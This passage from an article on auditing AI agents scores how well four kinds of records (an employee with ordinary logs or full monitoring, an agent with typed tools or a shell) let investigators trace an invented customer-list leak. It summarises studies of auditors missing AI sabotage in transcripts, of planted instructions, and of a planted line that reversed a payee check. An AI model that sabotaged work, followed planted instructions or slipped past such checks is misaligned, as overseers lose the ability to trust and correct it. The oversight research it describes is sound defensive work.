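| 2. Search the customer database | Target, outcome, authority | Authority | Nothing | Actor, target, outcome, authority |
| 3. Export the list | Outcome, authority | Authority | Nothing | Actor, target, outcome, authority |
| 4. Look up Moreau's address | Whole action | Authority | Outcome | Whole action |
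| 5. Email the list, which the filter blocks | Authority | Authority | Nothing | Actor, authority |
| 6. Remove the bank details | Actor, outcome, authority | Authority | Nothing | Whole action |
| 7. Keller approves a second attempt | Whole action | Target | Nothing | Whole action |
| 8. Email the corrected list | Authority | Authority | Nothing | Actor, authority |

With ordinary logs, the approval is missing because Keller gave it in a chat that the company does not keep. The laptop shows when the file last changed, but not who changed it or what they removed. Monitoring captures the chat, in which the employee asks whether to send the list "to Moreau" and Keller agrees. But neither says which Moreau, so the target of the approval is missing. Keller's original request was spoken, and nothing on the employee's screen connects the later steps to it.

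The typed agent's runtime records nearly everything, but for privacy it omits the text returned when the agent opens a message or looks up a contact. The agent with a shell leaves little except server logs. It fetched the customer data with a script, and the database logged two requests without their contents. The server logs also wrongly list Keller as the actor throughout. A wrong name doesn't help the investigator, so it counts as missing here.

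### Which rules an auditor can decide

Suppose the company has four rules:

| Rule | Employee, ordinary logs | Employee, full monitoring | Agent, typed tools | Agent, shell and browser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the sales team and its registered agents may export customer records | Decidable | Decidable | Decidable | Undecidable: actor missing |
| A manager must approve the exact file and address before customer records go outside | Undecidable: approval missing | Undecidable: address missing from the approval | Decidable | Undecidable: approval missing |
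| Nobody may resend a blocked attachment unchanged | Decidable | Decidable | Decidable | Decidable |
| Every export must have a manager's request behind it | Undecidable: authority missing | Undecidable: authority missing | Decidable | Undecidable: authority missing |

The export rule is decidable for the employee only if the company accepts that the account's owner was the person using it. The attachment rule is decidable in every case because the mail server keeps a hash of each attachment, whoever sends it.

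Full monitoring recovers twice as many fields as ordinary logs, but it doesn't make any more rules decidable. An approval form with a space for the recipient's address would have been more useful here than the keystrokes and screen images.

The typed agent's record, the best of the four, shows that the agent complied with all four rules, yet the customer list still reached the wrong person. Keller had approved the outside address, presumably without noticing which Moreau it belonged to.

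### The scores

The incident has five phases: preparation (actions 1 to 4), the blocked attempt, the correction, the approval and the final email.

| Measure | Employee, ordinary logs | Employee, full monitoring | Agent, typed tools | Agent, shell and browser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action coverage | 5/8 (0.63) | 8/8 (1.00) | 8/8 (1.00) | 4/8 (0.50) |
| Record fidelity | 20/30 (0.67) | 40/48 (0.83) | 46/48 (0.96) | 12/24 (0.50) |
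| Lifecycle coverage | 4/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 3/5 |
| Decidable rules | 2/4 | 2/4 | 4/4 | 1/4 |
| Completeness of attribution | 0/8 | 1/8 | 8/8 | 0/8 |
| Integrity level (assumed) | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Why the actor did it | Weak: an interview, with few records to check it against | Fair: messages, keystrokes and an interview | Weak to fair: a summary of the reasoning, and reruns if the investigator can restore the context | Very weak: no transcript, and perhaps no sign that an agent was involved |

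The two agents have the highest and lowest scores, even though both could run on the same model. In this example, the setup therefore matters more than whether the actor is a person or an agent.

The attribution scores understate how traceable the employee's actions are. Monitoring identifies the employee in every action they took, but those actions score zero because the record doesn't link them back to Keller. An investigator could ask Keller about the request, but the measures cover only what is in the record.

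Removing the authority field from the typed agent's record tests the proposition. Fidelity falls from 46/48 to 38/48, or 0.79, which still looks respectable. But completeness of attribution falls from 8/8 to 0/8, and it becomes impossible to determine from the record whether the agent followed the rule that every export needs a manager's request.

### How the ranking depends on the question

| Question | Records, from most to least useful |
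|---|---|
| Did anyone break one of the four rules? | Typed agent; the two employee records, tied; shell agent |
| Was it carelessness or sabotage? | Monitored employee; ordinary employee and typed agent, about equal; shell agent |
| Did an outsider plant the instruction, if the message is still in the mailbox? | Typed agent; monitored employee; ordinary employee; shell agent |
| Did an outsider plant the instruction, if someone has deleted the message? | Monitored employee; ordinary employee; typed agent; shell agent |

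Only the ranking for broken rules follows from the scores. The others are judgements based on the kinds of evidence discussed earlier.

The monitored employee's record is the most useful for telling carelessness from sabotage, because the investigator can compare an interview with what the employee typed and read. Even a full record of activity may not be enough by itself. In Shenoy, Zang and colleagues' *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), human auditors with such records did not reliably distinguish sabotage from honest work, and they fully identified the method of sabotage in only 17 percent of cases.

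For a planted instruction, the text of the message matters most, and it is one of the two fields missing from the typed agent's record. If the message is still in the mailbox, the investigator can restore the text and rerun the agent with and without it. If the message is gone, the record shows only that the agent opened something from a certain sender just before it searched the database, whereas the employee might remember what the message asked for. The investigator therefore can't tell from a fidelity of 0.96 that the most important field for this question is missing.

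Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, measured how much such links matter. They built software that records every movement of content between an agent's context, history, memory and environment, including which input each output came from, and tested it on 240 runs. Half of the runs had planted faults, such as hidden instructions and reused approvals. The full record revealed 98.3 percent of the faulty runs, while a log of tool calls alone revealed 16.7 percent, and neither produced false alarms.

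The full record also led to the exact step at fault in 98.3 percent of the faulty runs. Without the links between inputs and outputs, this fell to 48.3 percent. The researchers chose the faults and designed the record to expose them, so these figures probably overstate how well it works. But the drop is a good reason to add a seventh field for the input behind each action.

*Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) describes a method that takes an auditor's question in ordinary language and traces the evidence relevant to it. Earlier tools looked for the single most important cause of an action. With this method, a question about the recipient and a question about the file could lead to different parts of the same session.

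### Weaknesses of the method

The scores above were easy to calculate because the incident is invented and the true number of actions is known. In a real incident, an auditor who finds five actions does not know whether there were eight. Nian and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with phases, since their measure cannot distinguish an approval that never happened from one that nobody recorded. They suggest marking the start and end of each phase. A company can also stage an incident, write down each action as it happens, and score the logs against that list.

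There are no agreed thresholds either. Nian and colleagues call a run auditable if coverage, fidelity and the other main measures all reach levels that the company sets, but they don't suggest what those levels should be. The monitored employee's record would pass a minimum fidelity of 0.8 but fail one of 0.9. It would also fail any attribution threshold above 0.125. Official guidance may eventually help, but in October 2026 NIST was still developing its security controls for single agents and groups of agents, according to its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*.

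Another weakness is that the measures give credit for a field that is present even if it is false. If Keller's name counted as the actor in the shell agent's record, the record's fidelity would rise from 12/24 to 16/24, the same 0.67 as the employee with ordinary logs. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, found false entries in a public archive of agent tests. In 68 percent of 2,334 records, the list of the agent's actions included actions by the grading program. In 58 records, the agent had made no tool calls, yet the list showed the complete correct solution. Counting only missing entries would not have revealed these errors.

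An attacker can also create false entries. Kekatos and colleagues checked whether agents sent money only to known payees, then planted one line that made the attacker's account look familiar. This reversed the verdict in 94 percent of the banking runs that the check had flagged. When the check accepted only account details returned by a lookup the agent itself had made, the planted line no longer worked. On records without an attack, the two versions of the check gave the same results, so a company would not discover the weakness by testing on ordinary work.

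The measures also cover only rules that a machine can check, and following such a rule doesn't always serve its purpose. For example, deleting a single row from a blocked attachment would satisfy the rule against resending it unchanged. The company cares whether the file still contains sensitive data, which depends on what the contents mean.

*Write Once, Check Many* (Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues, 2026) tests a more flexible approach on 900 agent sessions. A language model summarises each session once, without knowing the rules, and another model later checks the summary against rules written in ordinary language. For rules that combine several facts, such as a ban on emailing anyone the user had not mentioned, the model checking the summaries ranked a violation above a compliant session about 78 percent of the time. A larger model that reread the full sessions did so 71 percent of the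 time. But scripts supplied the correct answers for nearly all the rules, so they could have checked most rules without a language model. The method did poorly on rules about message content and when a summary left out who had taken each action.

Nian's group has not yet used the measures for a complete audit of one deployed system. Its evidence comes from separate tests of its own tools, all on open-source projects. The measures are useful for finding gaps and comparing setups, but there is no evidence yet that auditors reach correct verdicts when a system scores high.

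### A checklist for a real deployment

A company can use the following checks for agents, and most of them for employees too:

1. **Stage an incident.** Include a blocked attempt and an approval, and keep a separate list of what happened to score the logs against.
2. **Start from the rules.** Write down the fields needed to check each rule, then look for any that the logs never contain. Kekatos and colleagues propose twelve as a minimum, including the source of the data, an approval number, and the state of the system before and after each action.
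3. **Give every agent its own identity.** If an agent must use a person's account, the log should still show which actions were the agent's.
4. **Record exactly what a person approved.** For an email, this means the file and the full address. *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), a draft internet standard, calls for auditable records of prompts and approvals as well as tool calls.
5. **Keep the inputs.** An investigator needs the text the agent read and a link from that text to the actions that followed.
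6. **Check who writes each entry and who can change it.** Entries from testing or grading software should be labelled as such.
7. **Look at the connections between systems.** Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, which has no built-in standard for tracing or logging, as Duraphe points out in *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents*.
8. **Plan for missing logs.** Nian and colleagues propose that developers publish an "Auditability Card" with six questions, the last of which is what happens when logs are missing or separated from the agent's output. For their own tool, Aegis, they answer that it has no built-in recovery and depends on outside evidence.
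9. **Limit access to the record.** *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) warns that detailed logs can expose workers' actions, passwords and private data to people who do not need them. It recommends access by role, limits on how long the company keeps the data, and a way to extract only what a dispute requires.
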